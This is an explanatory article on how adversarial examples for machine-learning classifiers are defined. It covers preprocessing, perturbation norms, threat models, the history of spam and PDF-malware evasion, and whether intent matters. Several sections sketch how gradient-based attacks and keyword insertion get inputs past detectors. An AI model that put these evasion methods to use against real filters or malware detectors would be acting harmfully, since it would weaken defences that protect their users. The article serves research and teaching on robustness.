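# What makes an input adversarial, and how the answer depends on attacker access and preprocessing

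## How a signal reaches a model's decision

An adversarial example is an input that someone has made to cause a machine-learning model to err. A machine-learning model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer has tuned on examples until the function mostly gives right answers, such as the name of the object in a photograph, the words in a recording, or whether an email is spam. Adversarial examples came to wide notice around 2014, when researchers altered photographs so slightly that people saw no difference, but image-recognition models gave the wrong label. The term has since spread to sound, text and computer programs. Definitions differ over whether the change must be small, whether it must be intentional, and what counts as an error. These disputes are easier to follow if the reader knows the steps between a file and the model's answer, because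 whether a changed file causes an error depends on what happens to it in those steps.

### From file to decision

A phone photograph of a goldfish might be 4,000 pixels wide and 3,000 high. The phone stores it as a compressed JPEG file, so software first has to decode it. Decoding produces three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue, or 36 million numbers in all.

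Few image models accept an input of that size. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, takes squares of 224 by 224 pixels. PyTorch, a software library that distributes trained copies of it, documents the steps for preparing a photograph. The software first shrinks the picture until its shorter side measures 256 pixels, computing each new pixel as a weighted average of old ones nearby. It then cuts a 224-pixel square from the centre. Finally, it divides every value by 255, subtracts a fixed mean for that colour and divides by a fixed spread, so a red value of 200 becomes about 1.31. The phone picture shrinks to 341 by 256 pixels, and the central square covers only 57% of that, so a goldfish at the far left edge never reaches the model. The model receives an array of 150,528 numbers, roughly one for every 239 in the decoded photograph.

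ResNet-50 turns the array into 1,000 scores, one for each category, and the software reports the category with the highest score. With the original set of parameters, that answer is correct for 76% of the ordinary photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, so nearly a quarter of the answers are wrong even without an attacker. Image models also differ in how they prepare a picture, and PyTorch's developers note that there is no standard way to do this for a pretrained model.

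Sound goes through more steps. Suppose the same phone records a five-second voice memo, measuring the air pressure at the microphone 48,000 times a second. Decoding the file gives 240,000 of these measurements, called samples. Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, works on 30-second chunks of audio at 16,000 samples a second. The software therefore resamples the memo to 80,000 numbers, which removes every vibration faster than 8,000 cycles a second, and fills the remaining 25 seconds with silence. It then computes a log-Mel spectrogram, a grid that records how much energy the sound has at each pitch and moment. Keras' *WhisperAudioConverter*, one implementation of this step, uses a window of 400 samples (25 milliseconds) that moves forward 160 samples (10 milliseconds) at a time. At each position it measures the energy in 80 bands of pitch, so thirty seconds of audio become 3,000 columns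 of 80 numbers. The model's encoder condenses this grid, and its decoder writes out text piece by piece. Because the output is a sentence rather than a label from a fixed list, it can be slightly or wholly wrong.

Both journals of processing fit one short notation, which Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, use for images. Write x for the original input, t for the preprocessing and f for the model. The whole system is f∘t, read "f after t", and it means

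(f∘t)(x) = f(t(x)).

The function on the right, t, acts first. For the photograph, x is the array of 36 million numbers, t(x) is the array of 150,528, and f(t(x)) is "goldfish". The boundary between t and f is partly conventional, since one could count computing Whisper's spectrogram as the first stage of the model. Usually, t includes the fixed procedures that engineers wrote, and f includes whatever the computer learned from data.

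The notation distinguishes two places where a change can enter. Someone who alters the photograph before the system receives it gets the answer f(t(x + δ)), where δ is the alteration. Someone who could alter the model's input after preprocessing would get f(t(x) + δ). *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) treats the first case as more realistic, with a compromised camera as its example. Much research has nonetheless studied f alone. Sitawarin and colleagues point out that researchers had mostly used bare models in the laboratory to evaluate attacks that rely on a system's visible decisions.

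### Measuring a change

The alteration δ, called a perturbation, is the changed input minus the original, entry by entry. For example, four grey pixels in a row might give the signal x = (100, 120, 140, 160). If someone changes it to x′ = (103, 120, 136, 160), then δ = (3, 0, −4, 0).

*Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) describes the three measures of size that most of the literature uses, and each gives a different result.

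- The L∞ norm is the largest single change, ignoring its sign. Here it is 4.
- The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Here it is √(9 + 0 + 16 + 0) = 5.
- The L0 norm is the number of entries changed. Here it is 2. (Strictly this is not a norm, since doubling every change leaves the count as it was, but the name has stuck.)

A budget, written ε, is the largest perturbation size allowed, so ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Which perturbations fit the budget depends on the norm as well as on ε. A second perturbation, (2, 2, 2, 2), has an L∞ norm of 2, an L2 norm of 4 and an L0 norm of 4. A budget of 3 allows only the second perturbation if it limits the largest change (L∞), and only the first if it limits the number of changed entries (L0). For a fixed change per entry, the L2 norm also grows with the length of the signal. Adding one brightness level to each of the 150,528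 numbers in a ResNet-sized picture gives an L∞ norm of 1 and an L2 norm of about 388.

Under one common definition, an input x′ = x + δ is an adversarial example for a model f if f(x′) ≠ f(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. For a deployed system that preprocesses its input with t, the definition uses f∘t in place of f.

### Why a gradient helps an attacker

A random perturbation usually achieves little, so an attacker looks for the direction in which a small change most affects the model's score. The gradient gives this direction. It lists how fast the score rises or falls as each entry of the input changes slightly while the others stay fixed.

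A toy detector shows how much turns on direction. Let it flag the four-number signal as suspicious whenever the score

g(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 147

is above zero. For x = (100, 120, 140, 160) the score is 3, so the detector flags it. The gradient is (2, −1, 0.5, 0): raising the first entry by one adds 2 to the score, raising the second takes 1 away, and the fourth has no influence at all. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 1 lowers the first entry, raises the second and lowers the third, each by 1. The score drops by 3.5 to −0.5 and the flag disappears. Adding 1 to every entry uses up the same budget and *raises* the score by 1.5. With an L2 budget of 1 even the best possible change takes off only about 2.3, and the detector still flags the signal.

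The effect is larger for real inputs, which have far more entries. Suppose a score depends on 150,528 numbers, with a slope of 0.01 for each. Moving every number by one unit in the direction that raises the score raises it by about 1,505. Moving every number by one unit up or down at random is an equally small change by all three norms, but it typically shifts the score by only about 4.

In a neural network (a model built from many layers of simple functions), the slopes change as the input changes, so an attacker takes a short step, recomputes the gradient and steps again, staying within the budget. The calculation is much the same as the one used to train the network, except that the attacker adjusts the input instead of the parameters. To attack a whole system, the attacker must also compute the slopes through t. A pixel that the crop discards has a slope of zero, however much it would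 have affected the model's output.

### Threat models and where they came from

All this assumes an attacker who can compute gradients and change any entry at will. A threat model is an explicit statement of such assumptions. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field's first decade, bases its threat model on the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. The goal may be any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer. The attacker may know the training data, the features the model uses, the learning method and the trained parameters, or very little of this. Capability covers what the attacker can alter, and under what constraints. Tampering with the training data is called poisoning, while an attacker who can only alter inputs to a finished model is attempting evasion, the category that includes adversarial examples. The constraints depend on the object being altered.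 A malicious program, for instance, must still work after the changes.

This way of thinking came from computer security, where it was first applied to junk email. Spam filters of the early 2000s scored a message by its words. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) saw only two ways to get past such a filter: add more words typical of honest mail, or use fewer words typical of spam. These tricks were failing at the time, and Graham's own filtering rate was still above 99.7%. Within months, John Graham-Cumming, author of the spam filter POPFile, automated the adding of words. According to a BBC interview excerpted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), Graham-Cumming mailed himself one message 10,000 times, adding random words to each copy. He used the copies that got through to train a second, "evil" filter, which learned which added words helped a message get past the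 first.

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modeled the contest between spammer and filter as a mathematical game. Each change to a message has a cost, and the spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that gets the message past the filter. If that set costs more than a delivered message is worth, the spammer leaves the message alone. The size of a change measured the spammer's expense, not whether a reader would notice it. The spammer also had complete knowledge of the filter. A year later, Lowd and Meek dropped that assumption in *Adversarial Learning* and allowed the spammer only to submit messages and see the verdicts. They proved that against a linear filter, which adds up a weight for each word present, a manageable number of queries is enough to find a passing message with at most twice the minimum number of word changes.

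Many researchers hoped that nonlinear models, whose scores are not simple weighted sums, would resist attacks better. Biggio and Roli recount that Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files in 2013, succeeded with only 0.025% of the files, and took this as a sign of robustness. But their attack was suited to linear detectors. Šrndić and Laskov then worked with Biggio, Corona and colleagues on *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (first published in 2013, online in its present form in 2017), which used an attack that followed the gradient.

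The detectors in that experiment counted about 100 keywords in each PDF. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removal tends to break the file. Five to ten additions were enough to get almost every malicious file past a linear detector. An attacker who did not know the detector's parameters and had to train a substitute model on 100 files did only slightly worse. Neural networks seemed much harder to evade at first because their scores were so flat across large regions that the gradient gave no direction to follow. When Biggio and colleagues added a term to the attack that pulled each file's features towards those of harmless files, it began to work on the networks too.

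Christian Szegedy and colleagues arrived at the same kind of search at about the same time, but without spammers in mind. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to understand what image networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change to a picture that would alter its label. They expected the object or its background to change visibly, but the changes were almost imperceptible. Szegedy's group called the altered pictures "adversarial examples". Serban and colleagues treat this term as equivalent to the older "evasion attack", as does a keynote timeline by Biggio (2025). But the two lines of work had different cases in mind. The spam researchers assumed an attacker with a purpose and costs to cover, who could rewrite half a message if it still sold the product. Szegedy's group assumed nobody in particular who would benefit, and was struck by how small the change was.

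One of the PDFs, with ten keywords added, gets past a detector that counts keywords, but a detector that ignores them would judge it exactly as before. A badly written export program could have produced the same file, byte for byte, by adding those keywords accidentally. Is being adversarial a property of the input, or a relation between the input, a system and an attacker?

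## What the definitions require: an attacker, an error, a starting point

The PDF from that badly written export program may or may not be an adversarial example, depending on the definition. Definitions differ on whether someone must have meant to cause an error, whether the error must actually happen, and whether the input must have started as another input that the model handled correctly.

### From the smallest change to the attacker's purpose

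The first definition had a starting point built into it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took an image x that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change δ that would give it some other label l. In symbols:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = l and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

The last condition keeps each of the image's m numbers within the valid brightness range, from 0 to 1. Finding the exact minimum is hard when the model is a neural network, so the group used an approximate search. It penalised both the size of the change and the loss, a number that falls as the model's output moves towards the label l.

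Requiring the smallest perturbation makes a definition awkward because, taken literally, it admits the nearest image with the wrong label but excludes one slightly further away that fools the model just as well. Serban and colleagues observe that the condition does not always hold in practice, because a model cannot distinguish a large perturbation from a small one. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) still defines an adversarial example by the minimal perturbation, but notes that researchers often fix a maximum size instead because the true minimum is so hard to find.

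Szegedy's group also specified that the perturbation was not random, and their experiments show why. One small network for reading handwritten digits misread every digit after tailored changes with a typical size of 0.058 per pixel, while random noise of 0.1 caused no errors. In another test, the model still got 51% of digits right under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them.

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" that make a model give a wrong answer with high confidence. A worst-case perturbation is the one that does the most damage among all those of a permitted size. The word "intentionally" was new here. It meant that somebody had calculated the perturbation, but it did not specify what anyone might want from it.

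OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), a blog post co-written by Ian Goodfellow, added an attacker to the definition of adversarial examples, describing them as inputs that an attacker has "intentionally designed" to cause a model to make a mistake. This definition doesn't require an original image or limit the size of any change to one. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) conceded that the field had no standard definition but argued for this one, feeling "somewhat within my rights" because he had coined the term while helping to write Szegedy's paper.

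Goodfellow explained that the definition is broad enough to include inputs with no clean original. His example is a phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, a strange setting he had looked for in order to fool the model. A state-of-the-art vision model tagged the picture only as "material", while Goodfellow's family could tell that it showed fruit, and their best guess was an apple. Mistakes are judged against correct behaviour, which human perception only approximates, since people fall for optical illusions too. An input designed to fool a model is an adversarial example even if the model gets it right.

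Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, adopted this definition because they wanted research to match real attacks, many of which have no starting point. For example, spammers who put their advertisement into a picture to get it past a filter draw the whole picture themselves instead of altering a harmless one. Gilmer and colleagues therefore ask of every attack whether the attacker must start from a given input or can choose any input that works, sometimes with the added requirement that it look ordinary or carry the attacker's message.

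*SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), a survey that sorts attacks by what the attacker knows, keeps the requirement that somebody "specifically crafted" the input, but also requires the input to make the model output an incorrect answer. If the attacker made it from a benign sample, it is a *grounded* adversarial example. Szegedy's group took that starting point for granted, but here only the grounded subtype requires it.

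### What counts as an error

All these definitions speak of a mistake or a wrong label, and a mistake needs something to compare the model's answer with. Write c(x) for the reference label of x, the answer that counts as correct, and x′ for the changed input. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three different comparisons in the literature:

- Prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x). The model's answer differs from its own earlier answer.
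- Corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x). The answer differs from the correct answer for the original.
- Error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The answer is wrong for the input as it now stands.

In each case x′ must also lie within a set distance of x. The three comparisons agree if the model classified the original correctly, f(x) = c(x), and the change did not alter the correct answer, c(x′) = c(x). *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) still uses the three notions and calls them nearly equivalent in practice, since good models are mostly right and small changes rarely alter the correct answer. Perhaps for that reason, authors choose among them without much comment. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which proposes a defence, uses prediction change. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses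 the corrupted-instance notion, comparing the model's answer with the label of the original.

The first condition fails more often than "mostly right" suggests. ResNet-50 mislabels nearly a quarter of ordinary test photographs, and each of those satisfies the corrupted-instance formula without being altered. Under the prediction-change definition, a small alteration that corrects a wrong answer also produces an adversarial example, because the model's answer has changed. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, avoid this by requiring that the model be right about x and wrong about x′. They still ask whether a misclassified picture should count as adversarial relative to a correctly classified neighbour.

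When the second condition fails, the disagreement can be very large. Diochnos and colleagues show this with a family of toy problems. An input is a row of yes-or-no entries, like a form with boxes to tick, and a rule accepts the form only if certain boxes are all ticked. Suppose the correct rule requires ticks in boxes 1 to 3, the learned rule requires ticks in boxes 1 to 100, and a coin toss decides whether each box is ticked. The learned rule then rejects almost every form.

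To change the learned rule's answer, an attacker must tick every empty box among the hundred, which is 50 on average. Making the answer differ from the correct answer for the original form takes about 44 ticks on average. The number is lower because one form in eight already has the three ticks it needs, and the learned rule wrongly rejects it before the attacker does anything. To make the answer wrong for the altered form, the attacker only has to tick whichever of boxes 1 to 3 are empty, an average of 1.5, because the learned rule will still reject a form that should now be accepted. The rule therefore seems very hard to fool when measured by prediction change but very easy when measured by the error region. According to Diochnos and colleagues, a standard learning algorithm, FIND-S, produces overdemanding rules of this kind for many targets.

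They recommend the error region as the default because it is the only definition that guarantees the model is wrong about the input it is given. Using it requires knowing c(x′), the correct answer for an input that nobody has labelled. Goodfellow explains the usual limit on the size of a change as a way around this problem. If x′ stays close enough to x, it can inherit the label of x without a person having to look at it.

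### The definitions on hard cases

The table below applies six definitions to six awkward inputs. In the last two rows, an attacker redraws a handwritten 3, which the model had classified correctly, until it really is a 9. Under the three formal definitions, an input with no original is its own starting point, with δ = 0.

| Case | Szegedy and colleagues | Goodfellow | Fenaux and Kerschbaum | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
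|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attack: someone makes a small change, but the model stays right | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Slight camera noise that happens to fool the model | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Natural photograph that someone picks because it fools the model | No | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
| Picture that an attacker builds from nothing and that fools the model | No | Yes | Yes, but not grounded | No | Yes, if it has a correct answer | Yes, if it has a correct answer |
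| The 3 becomes a 9, and the model answers 9 | Yes by the formula, no by the wording | Yes, as a failed attack | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The 3 becomes a 9, and the model still answers 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

No row has the same verdict all the way across. The failed attack is the loneliest case, since only Goodfellow's definition admits it.

Whether noise counts as adversarial depends on where it comes from. A speck of dust on the lens has no purpose, so it falls outside every definition that requires one. But Gilmer and colleagues attacked a digit-reading model by drawing a straight line across the picture at a random angle and trying again if the model still read the digit correctly. The median number of tries before an error was six, although the model had the best defence then known for that set of digits against small changes to each pixel. Each line was random, and the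 only purposeful part of the attack was repeating it until the model made an error.

The third row is marked "Unclear" because the answer depends on what counts as "crafted". Goodfellow deliberately looked for a confusing apple, which is at least close to crafting one. Gilmer and colleagues describe clearer cases, in which users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a picture contains a hot dog, selected inputs but hardly crafted them. For amusement, these users photographed things that fooled the app, including a granola bar and a traffic cone.

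Whether a picture built from scratch counts as adversarial depends largely on whether it has a correct label. The correct label for the spammer's picture is "spam", but coloured static that a model confidently labels as an animal has no correct label unless "none of these" is a permitted answer. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* calls such pictures "rubbish class examples" and reserves "adversarial example" for slight modifications of real ones. Fenaux and Kerschbaum include in their set of labels the symbol ⊥, which conventionally stands for "no answer", so static can have a correct label and a model that labels it as an animal is wrong.

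The row in which the model correctly answers 9 shows a gap in the 2013 definition. Szegedy's formula requires only a new label, while the accompanying text describes an image that the model no longer classifies correctly. The group assumed that a change too small to see would never turn one object into another. That assumption is safe for photographs of cars, but a 3 and a 9 may differ by only a couple of pen strokes, so whether it holds for them depends on how large a change the rules allow.

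### Does somebody have to mean it?

The case for including intent in the definition comes from security, where attackers have goals. Ordinary testing assumes that inputs arrive independently and from the same source as the training data. Goodfellow points out that an attacker breaks both assumptions by choosing unusual inputs and sending the same successful one repeatedly. Suppose a model errs on one photograph in a hundred. Its ordinary users see an error rate of 1%, but someone who finds one of those photographs and keeps submitting it, unaltered, to the same model sees an error rate of 100%. Goodfellow calls this a test set attack. Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, hold that what matters about an adversarial example is that an adversary supplied it.

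The premise is right, but it doesn't support everything they conclude from it. The error rate rose because the sender kept resubmitting the photograph, and a threat model can describe that behavior. This doesn't mean that the photograph became a different kind of input when somebody saved it. The error can be called an ordinary model mistake that an attacker found and exploited, without leaving out anything a defender needs to know.

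Goodfellow's second argument is about measurement. Researchers want to report how often a model errs on adversarial examples, and if an input must cause an error to count as adversarial, that rate is 100% by definition. This is a good reason not to require success, at least when discussing such a rate, but a weaker reason to require intent. Researchers can report what share of a stated attack procedure's attempts succeeded without considering anyone's intent. They can also ask, as Diochnos and colleagues do, how likely it is that a randomly drawn ordinary input has an error-causing neighbour within the budget. This probability is informative even though its definition doesn't involve an attacker.

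The examples in the table support a better argument for requiring intent. Image spam and the apple in the bag have no starting point, so a definition that covers them cannot require a small change. Without that condition, the only formal notion left is the error region, and Diochnos and colleagues note that with a budget of zero this is the set of all the model's mistakes. Every mislabelled holiday photo would then be adversarial. The definition needs another condition to separate the spammer's image from the holiday photo, and the obvious candidate is that the spammer intended the mistake.

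The exported PDF is a problem for defining adversarial examples by intent. Under Goodfellow's definition, the attacker's file is an adversarial example but a byte-for-byte identical file produced by accident is not, so no software that examines only the file could identify which inputs are adversarial. At best it could identify which ones the detector gets wrong. Gilmer and colleagues accept this and deny that the example is "somehow special".

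Many useful terms depend on history. A forged signature may match the real one stroke for stroke, but a court still needs the word "forged". An investigator who wants to know whether a bank suffered an attack or a software fault is also asking about history. But an engineer who wants to know before release how a detector will treat files with ten extra keywords does not need to know what some future sender intends.

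Recent papers show the same division, probably unintentionally. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* describes adversarial examples as "deliberately perturbed", and *Random Logit Scaling* describes a perturbation "carefully crafted" by an attacker. In both, the formula that follows contains a model, an input and a change, but no term for purpose. Diochnos and colleagues go further, requiring only that a suitable x′ exist near x, even if nobody could find it in a reasonable time. A proof that a model has no adversarial examples within some budget has to be about existence in this sense, because a proof about attackers' intentions would not protect against accidents.

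Intent here means only the intent to make the model err. It does not require malice, despite words like "attacker" and "malicious". Szegedy's group searched for errors deliberately but wished nobody harm, and people who alter their own photographs so that a stranger's software misreads them also want a mistake.

It seems best to describe attacks by their intent and inputs by the error they cause, judged against a reference label. The exported PDF is then the same kind of input as the attacker's file, because this detector gets both wrong, but no attack has taken place until somebody uses the PDF.

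### The same search with another aim

A bank's software refuses a loan, and the applicant asks why. One kind of reply is a counterfactual explanation: the nearest alternative application that the software would have approved. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, gives the reply that the applicant would have got the loan with a salary €5,000 higher and one outstanding loan fewer. To find it, the bank can look for the x′ that minimises

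d(x, x′) + λ·d′(f(x′), y),

where d is the distance between the two applications, y is the desired answer, d′ measures how far the software's answer is from y, and λ sets how much weight that has. This is the kind of search that Szegedy's group ran on images. If intent were the whole difference between an explanation and an attack, the same x′ would be one or the other depending on who had asked for it.

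Some researchers accept something close to that. Freiesleben reports that Sandra Wachter and colleagues, who introduced counterfactual explanations to machine learning in 2017, described an adversarial example as a counterfactual by another name. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, also hold that the two are formally equivalent but say they differ in meaning, since a person can make sense of "€5,000 more salary" but not of a list of altered pixels. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identified conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactuals and adversarial examples are equivalent, and derived upper bounds on the distance between their solutions.

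Freiesleben disagrees, and wants a distinction "independent of the agent's intentions". Freiesleben imagines a perfect model, one that gives the correct answer wherever there is one. Such a model still has counterfactuals. For a picture of a 3, the search finds a similar-looking 9, which the model correctly calls a 9. But nobody can fool the model, so it has no adversarial examples. The two therefore differ in that a model must misclassify an adversarial example, but may classify a counterfactual correctly or incorrectly.

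The argument works only if "wrong" means wrong about the new input. Under the prediction-change or corrupted-instance notion, that similar-looking 9 is an adversarial example, and the perfect model may have any number of them. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues likewise point out that nothing can satisfy the error-region condition for an ideal classifier. Freiesleben's formal definition requires two of the three comparisons, both a changed prediction and an error about x′.

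Freiesleben's definition requires an error, so it excludes some deceptive inputs. In Freiesleben's example of an attack, a loan applicant claims two more pets than she has, because the software happens to reward pets and the bank will probably not check. If she is a bad risk, the approval is an error and her form is an adversarial example. But if she would have repaid and the bank had wrongly refused her, the lie produces the correct decision, so her form is not adversarial under this definition, although she deceived the software in the same way. The definition can also include an honest explanation. Suppose the bank tells a rejected applicant that the software would have approved her with €5,000 more. If an applicant with that extra money would in fact default, the approval would be a mistake, and the bank has produced an adversarial example while trying to help. Freiesleben accepts this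 and considers such cases useful for exposing faulty decisions. The lying applicant who would have repaid is harder to accommodate, because the problem with her form is the lie, whether or not the decision is correct.

Freiesleben also distinguishes counterfactuals from adversarial examples by their closeness to the original input. A counterfactual must be the nearest alternative, since otherwise it may include changes that made no difference and mislead the applicant about the cause. An adversarial example only has to lie within a chosen distance, and an attacker may prefer one further from the original because it is more likely to fool other models. Szegedy's 2013 formula minimizes the change, so by this distinction it describes a counterfactual.

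The search usually finds errors when it runs on photographs and sensible advice when it runs on loan applications. Freiesleben attributes this to the number of values in a photograph, which is so large that the training pictures cover only a minute part of the possibilities. The nearest image with a different label is therefore almost always unlike anything in the training data, and the model's answers there are unreliable. A loan application has a few columns with plain meanings, and models extrapolate better there. The choice of the distance d also matters. People who write explanations prefer a distance that favours changing few features, so that the applicant can understand the advice, while people who attack image models usually want one that favours changes nobody will notice.

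## Small and imperceptible: by what measure, and to whom

Researchers who attack image models usually want changes that nobody will notice, and they try to get them by limiting the size of the perturbation. Their papers then call the result minimal, bounded, imperceptible or harmless to the meaning, as if these words were interchangeable. They name four different conditions:

- A perturbation is minimal if no smaller one changes the model's answer.
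- It is within budget if its norm is at most ε.
- It is imperceptible if people cannot tell that anything has changed.
- It is label-preserving if the reference label stays the same, so that a picture of a 3 still shows a 3.

A change can be minimal, imperceptible, label-preserving or within a set budget, and none of these properties implies all the others. For Freiesleben's perfect model, the smallest change that turns the answer from 3 to 9 is one that really makes the digit a 9. People can see that change, it alters the label, and it may exceed the budget. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels, which fits a typical budget for the number of changed entries. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to see but exceeds almost any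 budget. When a pirate crops a boxing broadcast to get it past a copyright filter, every viewer can see the change, but the broadcast still shows the same match.

If the reference label is what a careful person would say, then an imperceptible change almost automatically preserves it, because that person would give the same label to two pictures that nobody can tell apart.

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) sets separate conditions for "unrestricted" adversarial examples, which are images altered with no norm limit on the pixel changes. The original image must have exactly one correct label, and the model must classify it correctly. After the alteration, the label that people most often choose must stay the same, but the model must give a different one. People's average rating of how modified the altered images look must also stay within a stated tolerance of their average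 rating for real images.

The single-label requirement matters because a picture can have more than one correct label. If a street scene contains both a bus and an ambulance, an attack that changes the model's answer from one to the other has not made the model wrong. In an experiment from *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), an attack cut a network's accuracy from 77% to 8%, but crowd workers who saw the whole pictures accepted 22% of the network's new labels.

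### Why noise of the same size does so little

A simple model shows how much the attacker gains by choosing the direction of every change. Its score is a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, with each weight either +0.1 or −0.1, and the budget is 0.01 per input. To raise the score, the attacker adds 0.01 wherever the weight is positive and subtracts 0.01 wherever it is negative. Each change contributes 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, always upwards, so the score rises by

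1,000 × 0.001 = 1.0.

Now let coin tosses choose the signs. Every input still changes by 0.01, but most of the contributions cancel out. What remains is typically about

√1,000 × 0.001 ≈ 0.03.

The chosen perturbation moves the score √1,000, or about 32, times as far. Random noise would have to change each input by about 0.32 to match it.

With n inputs of this kind, the ratio is √n, so it grows with input size. More inputs also let the attacker make each change smaller. With 100,000 weights of the same size, changes of 0.0001 can move the score by 1.0.

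Relying on so many weak inputs may help a model classify correctly. In a toy problem that Tramèr and colleagues analyse, each of d inputs leans towards the correct class by only 1/√d on average, and its random variation is far larger. One input alone is almost useless, but the sum of all d inputs predicts the class fairly well. With 10,000 inputs, each leans by 0.01, so an attacker who moves every input by 0.02 can make them all lean the other way on average.

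The arithmetic of a weighted sum is approximately right for a neural network over a very short distance, if the network's slopes change little there. This is consistent with an experiment by Szegedy's group, in which tailored changes made a network misread every digit, while noise nearly twice as large caused no errors. Researchers run similar noise controls on speech recognisers.

### Norms against eyesight

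Suppose a row of pixels crosses a thin white line on a black background and has the values (0, 0, 255, 255, 0, 0). If the line moves one pixel to the right, the row becomes (0, 0, 0, 255, 255, 0). A viewer would hardly notice, but two entries have changed by 255, the largest change possible. The usual L∞ budgets for colour photographs are 4 or 8 brightness levels. Gilmer and colleagues point out that for most images a one-pixel shift is subtle to people but large by any of these norms.

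In *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019), Jordan, Manoj and colleagues built attacks that combined noise of up to 8 levels per pixel with rotations of up to 7.5 degrees and shifts of a few pixels. At the same visual distortion, measured by automatic similarity scores, the combinations fooled models far more often than any single kind of change. Training a model to resist one kind of change did not protect it against the others.

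A norm budget can also allow changes that are obvious to people. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a set of pictures by Zhou Wang and Alan Bovik that are all equally far from a reference image by the L2 norm but look very different. Tramèr and colleagues pasted a pineapple over the goldfinch in a photograph, an L2 change of 19, and then added random noise with the same L2 norm to the original photograph. The noise is invisible, but the pineapple has replaced the bird. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) attributes such mismatches partly to norms treating all pixels alike, although people rely more on some, such as those that form edges.

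The evidence is mixed on whether a better measure would solve the problem. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) found in a behavioural study that no pixel p-norm fitted human perception, and neither did several alternatives, including structural similarity and a comparison of features inside a neural network. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tested LPIPS, a distance that compares the activity two images cause inside a trained network, and found a correlation of 0.94 with how easily people noticed an attack. Fazlija and colleagues later tested 15 measures that compare an altered image with its original, and even the best rarely correlated with human ratings above 0.3.

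These results conflict less than they appear to. The 0.94 figure comes from comparing seven kinds of attack, each at three strengths, while Fazlija and colleagues compared ratings picture by picture, for attacks that recolour or redraw a scene. A measure can rank a weak attack below a strong one without predicting which individual pictures will look odd.

There is also no simple formula for distance that will guarantee that a small change to a picture preserves its correct label. Suppose a distance placed every picture with the same label as x closer to x than every picture with a different label. Anyone could then label a new picture correctly by finding the nearest picture with a known label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself. A useful measure of how visible a change is may still be possible.

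Fazlija and colleagues instead asked people to judge six attacks of a kind that earlier papers had presented as imperceptible. Each of the 346 participants rated 50 real and 50 altered pictures from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Pictures altered by the least noticeable attack averaged −0.52, against 0.59 for the real pictures in the same test, and the attack fooled the model in 8% of attempts. The attack that fooled the model most often, in 92% of attempts, had scored best on automatic quality measures, but its pictures averaged −1.69, against 1.03 for the real ones. The target was a ResNet-50 trained to resist small changes, so the attacks may have had to alter pictures more than they would to fool an ordinary model.

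Fazlija and colleagues also require positive evidence that the average ratings of real and altered inputs lie within 0.2 points of each other. This is stricter than treating the absence of a significant difference as evidence of imperceptibility, as researchers often do, because a test with too few participants can miss a real difference. None of the six attacks met the stricter standard.

### Loudness and masking

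For sound, the usual measure of relative loudness is the decibel (dB). If a perturbation has amplitude a and the recording has amplitude A, the perturbation's relative level is

20 · log₁₀(a/A).

A perturbation with 10% of the recording's amplitude is at −20 dB, and one with 1% is at −40 dB. Many papers invert the ratio and report a signal-to-noise ratio, where a larger number means a quieter perturbation. *TransferBreaker* (2026) uses a ratio of 27 dB, so the perturbation has about 1/500 of the speech's energy. Because energy varies with the square of amplitude, that is about 4.5% of the speech's amplitude. The perturbation sounds like a steady background hiss and may be faintly audible in pauses, where no speech covers it.

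A decibel figure for a whole recording cannot show where the added sound falls or what it sounds like. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025), 20 listeners compared adversarial perturbations with white noise of equal energy and consistently rated the adversarial versions as better quality.

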